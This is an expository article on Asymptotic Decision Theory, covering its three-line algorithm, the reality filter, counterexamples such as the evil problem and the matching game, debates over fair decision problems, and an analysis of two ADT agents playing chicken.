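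Without continuity, an agent that perfectly imitates another may still get a lower payoff. A game show host who reads source code might give a million dollars to the program "always 1" and nothing to a longer program that also always takes action 1. Continuity rules out such hosts because it requires agents that converge to the same behaviour to converge to the same payoff. This corresponds to a common idea of a fair decision problem, in which an agent's reward can depend only on what it does, not on the reasoning behind it.

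But continuity also excludes some ordinary predictors. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 50%. The payoff then jumps at 50%. Appel's version of Agent Simulates Predictor avoids this by making the payment proportional to the probability of action 1. With accurate predictions, lowering that probability by one percentage point costs the agent 9,990 dollars.

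The convergence conditions exclude much more. In the game of naming the next bit of 0, 1, 0, 1, an agent that alternates correctly never converges to one distribution, so it can't be on the list. An agent that always says 0 can be listed, but its payoffs alternate between 1 and 0, so the embedder doesn't converge and the theorem doesn't apply to the game. Nor does it apply to many other problems where the best action or the stakes keep changing, such as deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Appel concludes that the conditions together exclude most games one could define, even predicting a sequence of bits.

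The revised theory has none of these conditions. It uses an ordinary argmax and compares average payoffs, which can converge even when the payoffs in individual rounds don't. The argmax agent can therefore play and win the bit game, but the revised theory has no general theorem to replace the one that was dropped.

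## Learning which decision problem one faces

The argmax agent can't find the right embedder by itself, so ADT adds a second layer that chooses one from a list. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* explains that in the original paper, a separate algorithm called DDT chose the embedder for SADT by picking the most favourable of those that might be equivalent to the real problem. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* combines both layers in a three-line algorithm.

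### The algorithm line by line

ADT takes as input a finite list of embedders, a finite list of agents to copy, a logical inductor, and a sequence of tolerances δ₁, δ₂, … that shrinks towards zero. Uₜ is the payoff the agent receives from the true environment in round t.

The first line gives the program a name for itself:

me = the source code of this ADT program, including its inputs

A standard construction in computability theory lets a program contain a description of its own code without an infinite regress. ADT never runs this code and uses only its name, "me", so that the market can price claims such as "me takes action 2 in round 40".

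The second line is the reality filter, which ADT applies to every embedder F on the list:

gapₜ(F) = | Eₜ(Fₜ(me)) − Eₜ(Uₜ) |

filterₜ(F) = 1 − gapₜ(F)/δₜ if the gap is below δₜ, and 0 otherwise

The first expectation is what ADT would earn this round if F described the problem correctly. The second is what the market expects ADT to actually earn. A correct embedder should make the two agree. The filter scores embedders on a sliding scale, where a gap of half the tolerance scores 0.5. It penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally.

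The third line makes the choice. Write amF for the argmax agent that uses embedder F. ADT finds the embedder with the highest value of

filterₜ(F) · Eₜ(Fₜ(amF))

and does whatever amF does. Since amF itself copies a listed agent, ADT ends up copying a simple program such as "always 1".

The filter in the second line inserts ADT into the embedder, because ADT can compare only its own payoffs with reality. The choice in the third line inserts amF instead, to determine how much the agent could earn if F were right.

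Choosing the most favourable embedder is less reckless than it may look, because optimistic mistakes tend to be corrected. When an agent overestimates an action, it takes the action and receives less than it expected, and the market updates on the result. Underestimating an action can stop the agent from ever trying it and discovering the mistake, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

### Three embedders over forty rounds

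Suppose a machine has two buttons, and ADT can copy "always left" or "always right". The left button really pays 0.5 and the right one 0.1. ADT has three embedders, with these invented payoffs:

| Embedder | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rosy | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bleak | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The next table shows three rounds of ADT, again with invented tolerances and market prices. The rows for the embedders show the filter score times the best payoff each embedder offers.

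| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Market's probability that ADT presses right | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Payoff the market expects for ADT | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Accurate | 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.31 | 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Rosy | 0.875 × 0.9 = 0.79 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Bleak | 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
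| ADT presses | right | left | right |
| ADT receives | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In round 1 the market has no data on the machine and estimates that ADT will earn 0.6. It assigns equal probability to ADT pressing either button, so Rosy's prediction for ADT is 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. This is only 0.1 away from the market's estimate, so Rosy scores well. ADT uses Rosy, presses the right-hand button and gets 0.1.

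By round 5, after several of these disappointments, the market predicts that ADT will press right again and earn about 0.2, while Rosy predicts that ADT will earn 0.86. The gap of 0.66 exceeds the tolerance, so Rosy scores zero. ADT now uses Accurate and presses left.

Rosy is back by round 40, because ADT has been pressing left for a while and Rosy is right about the left button. Rosy predicts 0.52 for ADT, close to the market's 0.48, so it nearly passes the filter in full. It still predicts 0.9 for the right button, so ADT tries that button once more.

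This can go on forever, but less and less often. Once the market has learned what both buttons pay, Rosy's gap is 0.8 times the probability r that ADT presses right. ADT therefore presses right exactly when

0.9 · (1 − 0.8r/δₜ) > 0.5, which means r < 5δₜ/9

This amounts to forced exploration with 5δₜ/9 in place of ε. The market's probability is about 11% when the tolerance is 0.2 and about 1.1% when it is 0.02. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the share of rounds that ADT wastes on the right button should shrink with it. Unlike an agent that is forced to explore, though, ADT has no reason to try an action that every embedder on its list predicts will be disastrous.

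### Does the filter test the right agent?

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that the filter inserts the wrong agent. The filter should instead insert the policy that ADT finally selects, and reject the embedder if that policy's predicted payoff is more than the agent can really get. In round 40 this test would reject Rosy, because Rosy's prediction for "always right" is 0.9 and the market's is 0.48.

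The proposed test could also reject a correct embedder. Suppose the market has come to expect that ADT will press right and earn 0.1. Accurate would have ADT copy "always left", which earns 0.5. Accurate then fails the test because 0.5 doesn't match 0.1, and the agent could keep pressing the worse button. The post suggests that the change might turn ADT into something like the agents that compare their own actions, but leaves the question open.

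A simpler weakness is that errors can cancel out. If the market gives 50% to each button and has learned their payoffs, it expects ADT to earn 0.3. An embedder that predicts 0.3 for both buttons then passes perfectly, although it is wrong about both. (Appel later strengthened the filter to check such cases separately.)

Two embedders can also give the same results for ADT but different results for every other agent. M, which changes only the move, and F, which also changes the prediction, do this when ADT is the player in Agent Simulates Predictor. The filter therefore gives them the same score in every round, and the choice between them depends on which offers the higher payoff.

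F offers 1,000,000 dollars for "always 1". M offers 1,000 dollars for taking action 2, plus 1,000,000 dollars times the market's probability that ADT takes action 1, so M offers more whenever that probability is above 99.9%. ADT then uses M and takes action 2, so the probability can't stay above 99.9%. When the probability is below 99.9%, ADT uses F and takes action 1. The probability therefore settles around 99.9%, and ADT takes action 2 in about one round in a thousand.

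If F is the true description, ADT earns about 999,001 dollars a round, 999 dollars less than "always 1". That is far more than the exploring agent's roughly 1,000 dollars, but the shortfall doesn't shrink over time. Appel says that ADT will always take one box if it learns to use the true embedder, but with M on the list it never fully learns to.

### Why a correct embedder eventually matches the payoffs

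The filter would be useless if it rejected correct embedders. Suppose the true environment works by running an embedder F on ADT, with fresh random bits in each round. Appel's first theorem says that the two expectations in the filter then converge:

Eₜ(Fₜ(me)) − Eₜ(Uₜ) → 0

The theorem is that the market's price for the actual payoff must approach its price for the embedder's payoff. This needs a proof because the two payoffs are different. Suppose F gives ADT a dollar with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The embedder's payoff is then worth 60 cents on average, but the actual payoff in any round is either a dollar or nothing.

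Suppose it doesn't, and in infinitely many rounds the market prices the embedder's payoff at 60 cents and the actual payoff at 50. In one such round, a trader could sell a share of the first and buy a share of the second, gaining 10 cents immediately. But this is risky, because the share it bought may turn out to be worthless.

So the trader spreads the trade over many rounds. If it trades a ten-thousandth of a share in each of 10,000 such rounds, it still collects 10 cents in total. By the law of large numbers, the shares it bought will be worth almost exactly as much as those it sold. The typical difference is about half a cent, so the trader almost certainly keeps most of the 10 cents.

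Each such trader makes only a finite profit, so the proof uses an infinite sequence of them. With probability 1, only finitely many earn less than half of their expected gain. The rest each earn at least 5 cents. A lemma from the logical induction paper combines these into a single trader whose profit grows without limit. No logical inductor allows that, so the price gap can't persist. The same argument with buying and selling swapped rules out a gap in the other direction.

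Nobody has to know in advance how many unlucky traders to leave out. Some number is right, so there is a trader that leaves out exactly that many, and under the criterion no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### The need for prompt feedback

The argument works only if the bets on actual payoffs settle. A payoff that comes from the outside world won't be in a list of theorems. Appel therefore requires "fast feedback", meaning that each round's payoff must be on the list of established facts by the next round. It may be listed as a narrow interval, because a payoff with infinitely many digits would be hard for traders to use.

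Until the list includes the payoff, a trader that bought a share for 50 cents has to allow for losing the full 50 cents. If the payoff of round t appeared only in round 2^t, the results of the first 30 rounds would take more than a billion rounds to arrive. Until then, traders could not use the money in those bets to correct later prices.

Even when feedback arrives promptly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the correct embedder passes the filter. It guarantees that the gap goes to zero, but the filter requires the gap to stay below a tolerance that also goes to zero, and the tolerance may shrink faster. If the gap were 1/√t and the tolerance 1/t, the gap at round 10,000 would be 0.01 and the tolerance 0.0001, so the correct embedder would score zero in that round and every later one. If every embedder on the list scored zero, ADT's choice would depend only on how it breaks ties.

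A tolerance that shrinks more slowly would help, but nobody has shown how slowly it must shrink. Appel's follow-up post, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), calls this the largest obstacle to extending ADT to growing lists of embedders, and says that it already arises with finite lists. Attempts to prove how quickly the correct embedder comes to pass the filter had failed, and Appel thought the rate might be too slow for any program to compute a bound on it.

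### A button that always shocks

The list of embedders has to be finite because optimism can fail badly on an infinite list. In Appel's example, a button might pay 1 unit every time, or it might give an electric shock the first n times and pay from then on, for any number n. The button actually shocks every time, but an optimistic agent keeps pressing it because, after any number of shocks, the next press might still be the first to pay.

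After the first shock, the agent can reject the embedder on which the button always pays. The embedder with one initial shock has been right so far and predicts that the next press will pay, so the agent presses again. It gets another shock and moves on to the embedder with two. Even after a thousand shocks, an embedder with a perfect record still predicts that the next press will pay. If there were only ten embedders of this kind, the agent would eventually reject them all and have no reason to keep pressing.

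This argument treats the filter as a check on each embedder's past predictions, but the algorithm's filter compares current expectations. Once the market has learned to expect shocks, the filter could reject the next optimistic embedder before the agent presses, but only in rounds where the market expects a press. If the market expects the agent to leave the button alone, the optimistic embedder would pass, as Rosy did in round 40. The agent might then press less and less often without ever stopping.

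One commenter on Appel's write-up suggested borrowing methods from bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Some of these methods can handle infinitely many machines. For ADT, this would mean subtracting a penalty from the value of more complex embedders.

Suppose each initial shock in an embedder's description lowers its value by 0.1, and leaving the button alone reliably yields 0.55. The embedder with no shocks is worth 1, the one with one shock is worth 0.9, and so on down to 0.6 for the one with four. The agent tries these five, gets five shocks and then stops, because the next embedder is worth only 0.5. If the button would have started giving a reward after five shocks, the agent stopped one press too early. A penalty that faded over time would eventually lead it to try again, but it would then get more shocks if the button never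 gave a reward.

Neither the comment nor the follow-up post proves that a penalty would work for ADT. The post considers lists that grow over time and describes obstacles to proving a theorem about them.

### Plans that take several rounds

Because an embedder covers only one decision, ADT also optimises each round separately. Suppose the left button normally yields a payoff of 0.5. The right button yields 0.1 but raises the left button's payoff to 1 for the next round. Alternating between the two buttons, starting with the right, yields an average of 0.55 a round, more than the 0.5 from always pressing left.

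ADT doesn't arrive at that plan even with an accurate embedder. In every round, the embedder assigns a higher payoff to left than to right, so the argmax agent copies "always left" and earns 0.5. The benefit of pressing right appears one round later, in the payoff of a different function. By then, the earlier press is a part of the situation that the argmax agent can no longer vary.

One way around this is to treat two presses as a single action. The plan "right, then left" earns 1.1 in total and "left, then left" earns 1, so ADT would choose the first once the payoffs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But this requires knowing how long the useful plans are, and the number of plans doubles with every extra press, passing a billion at 30 presses.

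## When copying a successful agent does not earn its payoff

Copying the best agent on a list helps only if doing the same thing earns the same payoff. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers whether this assumption is ADT's underlying mistake. ADT also relies on the assumption to succeed in Agent Simulates Predictor, so the post warns that if the assumption is at fault, any repair would probably make ADT fail on that problem.

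The assumption can fail when something in the problem responds to the copier and not to the agent it copies.

### The evil problem

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses an example from the forum user drnickbone. A player chooses between a blank box and a shiny box. Beforehand, a predictor works out which box the argmax agent would take and puts $1,000 in the other. The shiny box is worth $10 to the player. The predictor does this no matter who is playing, so the argmax agent always misses the $1,000, while other players may get it.

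Suppose the argmax agent has the correct embedder and a list containing "always blank" and "always shiny". Let p be the market's probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box this round. The expected payoffs are:

always blank: 1000p

always shiny: 10 + 1000(1 − p)

| Market's probability of shiny (p) | Always blank | Always shiny | Argmax agent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $300 | $710 | always shiny |
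| 50.5% | $505 | $505 | either |
| 70% | $700 | $310 | always blank |

If the market thinks the shiny box unlikely, the agent takes it, and if the market thinks it likely, the agent takes the blank one. The probability therefore settles where the two payoffs are equal:

1000p = 10 + 1000(1 − p), so p = 0.505

Each constant policy is then worth 505 dollars a round. The argmax agent gets an empty box every time, and the box is the shiny one in 50.5% of rounds, so it earns 5.05 dollars on average. (Appel's post gives 50.25%, 502.5 dollars and 5.025 dollars. But at 50.25% "always shiny" would be worth 507.50 and "always blank" 502.50, so the agent would not yet be indifferent.)

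The market's predictions are correct here. After each round, anyone can compute what the other box held, and it did hold 1,000 dollars. The market even comes to predict that the argmax agent itself earns only about 5 dollars. But the agent's rule compares only the agents on its list and doesn't use its own expected payoff. The agent therefore keeps earning 499.95 dollars a round less than either constant policy, so its regret grows linearly.

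Appel sees this as a weakness of every decision theory that treats the environment as a function and plugs actions into it. Against such a predictor, an agent using one of these theories always correctly rates the action it didn't take above the one it took. An agent that learned from the results of its own actions would do slightly better against a predictor aimed at it. If the predictor could also foresee its exploration, the agent would learn that it always gets 10 dollars from the shiny box and nothing from the blank one, and would settle for the shiny box.

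An agent could also do better by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor couldn't foresee. It would find the money half the time and earn 505 dollars on average. In Appel's story, the player can't randomize because they left the random number generator at home.

But randomising fails against some such predictors. Suppose there are ten boxes, and the predictor puts a prize in the one it calculates the agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if several tie. The agent can do no better than to choose each box with equal probability, which wins the prize one time in ten. All ten boxes then tie, so the prize is in box 1, and any other player who follows this reasoning can take that box and win every time.

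### Two winning policies with a losing mixture

The evil predictor targets one particular program. Appel's other counterexample involves no such hostility. A player must make the same move as an opponent, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the player. If the moves are left and right, and the player goes left with probability q, the chance of a match is

q² + (1 − q)²

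With a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, "always left" and "always right" each earn 1. SADT, the original paper's version of the argmax agent, gives each half the weight because their payoffs are equal. With q = 1/2, the formula gives SADT a payoff of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, half of what either agent earns alone. Making the cutoff η smaller doesn't help, because tied agents get equal weight however small η is.

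This problem meets the original theorem's conditions. Both listed agents settle on one behaviour, their payoffs settle too, and the payoff varies continuously with q. Yet SADT earns half a unit less per round than each listed agent, so the theorem is false as stated.

The proof fails at the step inferring that SADT's probabilities converge to those of an agent with the highest payoff. In the matching problem, "always left" goes left with probability 1 and SADT with probability 1/2, and that difference never shrinks. Continuity doesn't repair the proof, because it guarantees similar payoffs only when behaviour is nearly the same.

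The inference would hold if all the best agents ended up behaving alike. SADT would also match the best agent if blending several agents always earned the average of their payoffs, as it does in a problem where nobody predicts the player. In the matching problem, blending the player's moves also blends the opponent's, so their moves often differ.

An ordinary argmax has no trouble here. It copies one agent per round, the opponent makes the same move, and it earns 1.

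In the comments on Appel's write-up, one of ADT's inventors at first thought the proof might be valid and asked which step was wrong. Appel quoted the inference about SADT's probabilities, and the inventor agreed it was an error.

The inventor did not accept that the evil problem applied to the original theory. The original theorem describes what SADT does in the limit as η shrinks to zero, and this limit may not be computable. If it isn't, the predictor inside an embedder can't run the limiting agent, because an embedder has to be computable. The predictor could run SADT with η at 0.01 and put the money where that version won't look, but the theorem concerns ever smaller values of η.

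Appel agreed that the evil problem doesn't affect the original version, but said this was because its agents can output probabilities and so randomise perfectly. The inventor replied that taking the limit blocks the problem even without randomising.

Appel's post calls the theorem wrong beyond repair, while the inventor thought something like the proof might still work. The matching problem refutes the theorem under its stated conditions but doesn't rule out a version with an extra condition on ties.

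### What counts as a fair problem

No decision theory can win everywhere, because one can always invent a problem that punishes whoever uses it. The forum user Chris_Leong mentions one in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* that punishes everyone except alphabetical decision theorists, who take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Losing on such a problem doesn't show that a theory is bad, so researchers would like to define a class of fair problems on which a good theory should do at least as well as every rival.

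In the original ADT paper, a problem is fair if everyone who takes the same action gets the same payoff. This definition excludes the alphabetical prize, since two players could pick the same option for different reasons and receive different amounts. It includes Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, because everyone who takes one box gets the million.

But this class of problems also includes the evil problem, where anyone who took the blank box in a given round would get the same amount. One can build an evil problem for any theory whose choices a predictor can work out, so no such theory can match all its rivals on every problem in the class.

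A broader definition of fairness lets the payoff depend on the player's whole policy. In counterfactual mugging, two players can act the same way on heads and receive different amounts, because only one of them would have paid on tails. The problem is therefore fair under the broader definition, though it is unfair if the payoff may depend only on actions. Problems that reward a particular source code remain unfair. The evil problem remains fair because its predictor targets the argmax agent no matter who is playing, so a player's payoff depends only on which box the player's policy selects.

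Appel tried a condition of a different kind, called "regret-free". Let G be the embedder in question, amG the argmax agent that uses G, and amF the argmax agent that uses some other embedder F. G is regret-free if, for every F,

lim inf (t → ∞) of [ Eₜ(Gₜ(amG)) − Eₜ(Gₜ(amF)) ] ≥ 0

Both terms are payoffs in G. The condition is that an argmax agent with the correct description of the problem should expect to do at least as well in the long run as one with a false description.

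The evil problem fails this test because an agent can earn more with a false embedder than with the correct one. Let F be a false embedder under which the blank box pays 1 and the shiny box pays nothing. An argmax agent that believes F takes the blank box every round. In the real problem this earns $505, because the predictor is watching a different program, while the agent with the correct embedder earns $5.05.

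The problem becomes regret-free if the predictor instead foils whoever is playing. Then "always blank" earns nothing, "always shiny" earns 10, and the argmax agent copies "always shiny". Every other predictable player also gets either nothing or 10, so the argmax agent is no longer at a disadvantage. Appel considers this the fair way to model the evil problem.

The choice between the two versions resembles a dispute about Newcomb's problem. People who take both boxes often say that this choice dominates, meaning it is sometimes better and never worse. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents a theory on which agents choose the output of their decision procedure, argues that this is true only if we change the player's action while keeping the prediction fixed. If the prediction changes with the player's procedure, taking both boxes no longer dominates. The paper concludes that each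 way of constructing hypothetical cases has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories.

That point applies only partly to the evil problem. If the predictor holds a copy of the argmax agent's code and consults it no matter who plays, other players do leave with more money. Basing the prediction on the player's own code would describe a different predictor.

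For any agent on the argmax agent's list, there is an embedder that rewards exactly what that agent does. In a regret-free problem, the argmax agent must therefore expect to do at least as well as every agent on its list. Appel thus recovers much of the lost theorem, but largely by definition. The result leaves open whether ADT, which must also find the right embedder, does as well as an argmax agent that already has it. Appel conjectured that it would, then reported a counterexample to the first version in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*.

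Appel considered the definition inadequate because it protects only argmax agents. Suppose the predictor puts the 1,000 dollars in the box that an exploring agent won't take. The exploring agent settles on the shiny box and earns about 10 dollars, while the argmax agent takes the blank box and earns close to 1,000. The argmax agent has nothing to regret, so the problem satisfies the definition, even though the predictor treats the exploring agent just as the evil predictor treated the argmax agent.

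If we instead defined fairness relative to each agent, reasonable problems could count as unfair to simple agents. In the game of naming the next bit of 0, 1, 0, 1, an agent that always says 0 would do better if it followed the pattern, so the game might count as unfair to it under this definition. But the agent loses because it is simple, so a definition of fairness shouldn't count the game as unfair.

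### Is Agent Simulates Predictor fair?

These definitions matter for ADT because its main success is in Agent Simulates Predictor, and people disagree about whether that problem is fair. Chris_Leong accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the predictor responds only to the player's decision. In Agent Simulates Predictor, however, the predictor can follow only programs below a certain level of complexity. A simple program that takes one box gets the million, but a program that makes the same choice after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow might find the box empty.

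One respondent agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. This person had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory, which chooses policies instead of single actions: one-player games, programs with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop), and formulas in a provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of these classes, and the respondent had not found a suitable class of ordinary programs.

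Another respondent argued that the problem is fair when considered over a long sequence of rounds, as in ADT. In each round, the agent and the predictor have enough computing power to know everything that happened earlier, and the predictor is a logical inductor. If a program keeps following a policy, the predictor eventually learns it, however complicated the source code is, so only the policy matters in the long run.

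Both arguments can be right. A complicated program that always takes one box may miss out on the million in each of the first thousand rounds, but that doesn't affect its long-run average. Chris_Leong's objection still applies to someone who meets the predictor only once. ADT's guarantees concern long runs, so the repeated version is the appropriate test of it.

Others doubted that fairness was worth defining. A respondent in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* thought it was enough that the problem captures something about real bargaining. For example, suppose a person and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person writes 9, expecting the predictor to foresee this, and the predictor writes 1 because any larger number would leave it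 with nothing. The predictor therefore gets $8 less than the person, despite being better at predicting.

Chris_Leong replied that life can be unfair, and that in some games being too clever gives other players a reason to remove you. The respondent saw no reason to exclude a problem that a good theory might be able to solve. Chris_Leong suspected that a theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others. The respondent answered that an agent could combine a theory that is good at such problems with one that is good at the rest, by first working out which kind of problem it faces.

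That answer does not fully settle the question, because working out which kind of problem one faces takes computation, and in Agent Simulates Predictor too much computation can make a player impossible to predict. The combined theory would have to recognise the problem with little enough computation for the predictor to follow.

Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski had a related argument in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy held that an agent that cares mainly about the current round should take both boxes, because the predictor's response comes too late to matter to it. On this view, the agent's low later income results from its preferences, not from a failure of its decision theory.

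Demski agreed that this holds when the predictor's first guess is random or fixed. But a logical inductor with the agent's source code might predict correctly from the first round by learning from similar cases. An agent that predictably took one box would then earn more even in the first round, so impatience couldn't justify taking both boxes. Kosoy objected that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could always work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski accepted that it could, but replied that it would have no reason to do so.

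By the end they agreed on some points. Kosoy described an agent that could learn that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and the agent avoids running programs that take too much computation for the predictor to simulate. Such an agent would influence the prediction by limiting how much it computes.

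## Two copying agents in a game of chicken

So far, agents using ADT have mostly faced predictors. They can also face each other, in which case each chooses whom to copy while the other does the same. Researchers examined this case using chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver gets the best outcome by going straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash.

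*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses these payoffs:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go straight | 1 | 0 |

Swerving has a payoff of 0.8 here whatever the other driver does, whereas in most versions of chicken its payoff is lower if the other driver goes straight. Going straight has a payoff of 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is the probability that the other driver swerves. It is the better choice when that probability is above 80%.

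Two ADT drivers play this game round after round. Both run the same program on the same market prices, so they always pick the same agent to copy. If that agent doesn't randomise, they also make the same move.

### Three embedders for the same game

To decide whom to copy, ADT has to estimate what other agents would earn in its place, and that depends on how the other driver would respond to the replacement. Abram Demski compared three possible embedders in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which the archive of GreaterWrong dates to 17 November 2017:

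- Copy: the inserted agent drives both cars.
- Spoofer: the inserted agent drives one car. The other driver is an ADT agent that knows which agent it faces and makes the best response to it.
- Delusion: the inserted agent drives one car. The other driver is an ADT agent that believes it faces ADT, whichever agent is really there.

For the two simplest agents, the embedders give these payoffs:

| Embedder | Always swerve | Always straight |
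|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spoofer | 0.8 | 1 |
| Delusion | 0.8 | the probability that ADT swerves |

Under Copy, both drivers are "always straight", so they crash. Under Spoofer, the other driver knows its opponent will go straight, so it swerves. Under Delusion, the other driver does whatever it would do against ADT, so the payoff depends on the market's prediction of what ADT will do.

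Demski would have called Delusion the real embedder. He did not invent the name Delusion, but he kept it because he thought it very debatable which embedder represents the situation better. If someone secretly changed the program in one car, Delusion would be correct, because the other driver would carry on as before. Copy would be correct if the manufacturer installed the same program in every car, because changing that program would change both drivers. As with M and F in Agent Simulates Predictor, ADT's payoffs can't determine which embedder is correct.

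### The argument that ADT crashes into itself

Demski's argument begins with the case where ADT itself is the inserted agent. Copy puts ADT in both cars. In Spoofer, the other driver knows that it faces ADT, and in Delusion, the other driver correctly believes that it does. All three embedders therefore describe the actual game. They all pass the reality filter, because it checks only whether an embedder gives the right payoff for ADT.

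ADT then uses the embedder that offers the most. Copy offers 0.8 for "always swerve". Delusion offers less than 1 unless the market assigns probability 1 to ADT swerving. Spoofer offers 1 for "always straight" whatever probability the market assigns, so ADT uses Spoofer and goes straight.

The other driver runs the same program and reaches the same conclusion, so both go straight and get 0, although either could have gotten 0.8 by swerving.

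Demski describes the mistake as each agent thinking that it moves first. In chicken, a driver who visibly locked the steering wheel before the other had decided would win, because the other driver's best response would be to swerve. Spoofer describes each driver as moving first, but they can't both do so.

Demski accepted that chicken falls outside the conditions of ADT's original theorem, but he found this answer uninteresting because it doesn't explain why the algorithm fails there. He also didn't blame the copying step, since "always straight" is the best agent to copy under Spoofer.

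The existing filter accepts the embedder, Spoofer, because it inserts ADT, which Spoofer describes correctly. Demski's proposed filter inserts the policy that ADT finally selects. It would reject Spoofer, which predicts a payoff of 1 for a driver that the market expects to earn 0.

The only comment on *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggested requiring both checks. If ADT responds to embedder F by selecting policy π, F should approximately satisfy

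E(F(π)) = E(F(ADT)) = E(U)

where U is the actual payoff. For Spoofer, the three values would be 1, 0 and 0. The commenter thought that any reasonable account of hypothetical choices must meet this condition, but was not sure that meeting it would be enough.

According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, researchers set ADT aside for a while because of the crash. Appel wrote the post partly to show that this was a mistake.

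### One embedder or three

Appel replies that the original argument treats two different programs as the same because both are called "ADT". In the real game, the other driver runs ADT with all three embedders on its list. In Spoofer, the other driver has only one embedder, which describes a game against the inserted agent. That driver learns to swerve against "always straight" and to go straight against "always swerve".

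Once the two are separate, the argument for a crash fails. Suppose ADT with three embedders ended up going straight every time. The real drivers would crash in every round and earn 0. But in Spoofer, the one-embedder driver would learn that ADT goes straight and would swerve, so Spoofer would predict a payoff of 1 for ADT. The filter would reject Spoofer because the predicted and actual payoffs differ by 1, which exceeds any small tolerance.

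ADT would then have to use Copy or Delusion. Copy favours swerving, and so does Delusion here, because it describes a game against a driver who always goes straight. ADT would therefore swerve, which contradicts the assumption that it goes straight every time.

This shows that ADT doesn't settle on going straight. Appel adds that it converges to swerving, but this doesn't follow with the payoffs above. Once the market predicts that ADT will swerve more than 80% of the time, going straight yields more than 0.8 under Delusion, so ADT has a reason to go straight again.

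Spoofer would also pass the filter again if ADT nearly always swerved. Spoofer's driver would go straight, and ADT would get 0.8 for each swerve, the same as in the real game, where both drivers swerve. Spoofer would then again offer 1 for "always straight".

If the list contains only "always swerve" and "always straight", the market's probability of a swerve should therefore settle near 80%. Above that, ADT goes straight, and below it, ADT swerves. Since both drivers make the same move, they crash in about one round in five and earn

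0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64

on average. That is much better than crashing every time, but still 0.16 a round less than a driver who always swerves.

### Programs that act alike but earn different payoffs

One of ADT's inventors at first accepted Appel's reply, and wrote in a comment on *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* that researchers had evidently not been checking decision theory arguments rigorously enough. The inventor had doubts after looking again.

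The first doubt was whether the original theory allows a game of chicken against ADT, because, as with the evil problem, an embedder may be unable to contain the limiting agent. The inventor avoided this by giving both drivers the same fixed cutoff η and writing it into the embedders.

The inventor then described a version of Spoofer in which the other driver is the real ADT program and knows whom it faces. If ADT is the inserted agent, this is exactly the real game, so the embedder must give ADT its real payoff and therefore always passes the filter. The embedder also gives a high payoff to a driver who never swerves, so ADT never swerves.

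Appel answered that this would work only temporarily. If ADT always goes straight, the market learns that ADT and "always straight" make the same move, and should then predict the same payoff for both. Spoofer gives "always straight" a payoff of 1, so the market would predict that Spoofer gives ADT 1 as well. ADT actually gets 0, so the filter would reject Spoofer.

The inventor replied that Appel was inserting actions where the embedder needs agents. The payoff that Spoofer gives ADT is provably equal to the actual payoff, since both come from the same game between the same two programs. A logical inductor therefore learns to expect the same number for both, and that number is 0. Nothing forces it to expect the same for "always straight", because the other driver can tell the programs apart:

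| Inserted program | Its move | Other driver's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | straight | swerve | 1 |
| ADT | straight | straight | 0 |

The two inserted programs behave identically in every round, and one earns 1 while the other earns 0.

Appel then recalled the continuity condition from the original paper, under which two agents that converge to the same behaviour must converge to the same payoff. No embedder that meets this condition can produce the table above. The inventor agreed that the condition would rule out this version of Spoofer, and concluded that the answer might depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders.

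If ADT may consider cases where two agents that always act alike get different payoffs, Spoofer can pass the filter forever and both drivers crash every time. If two such agents must get the same payoff, Appel's argument holds and the drivers cannot keep crashing forever.

The exchange also showed a difference between the two versions of ADT. Under Appel's formal definition, an embedder receives only the action "straight", so it can't respond differently to different programs. This rules out the inventor's Spoofer without needing a separate continuity condition. Appel conceded that the two versions differed enough that the write-up needed to explain them more clearly.

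Excluding discontinuous embedders seems reasonable in this game. Copy and Delusion describe the real game, in which ADT drives both cars, equally well. But a driver who reads source code could yield to "always straight", which can't change its decision, and refuse to yield to ADT, which might. An agent that excludes discontinuous embedders cannot correctly describe a game against that driver.

### Copy and Delusion without Spoofer

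Appel's later example has no Spoofer but still ends in crashes. In it, ADT has only Copy and Delusion, and it can copy any of three agents: "always swerve", "always straight", and one that uses a random number generator to swerve 90% of the time.

The random agent is useful under Copy. Suppose an agent that swerves with probability q drives both cars, and each car has its own random number generator. Each driver earns on average

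0.8q + (1 − q)q = 1.8q − q²

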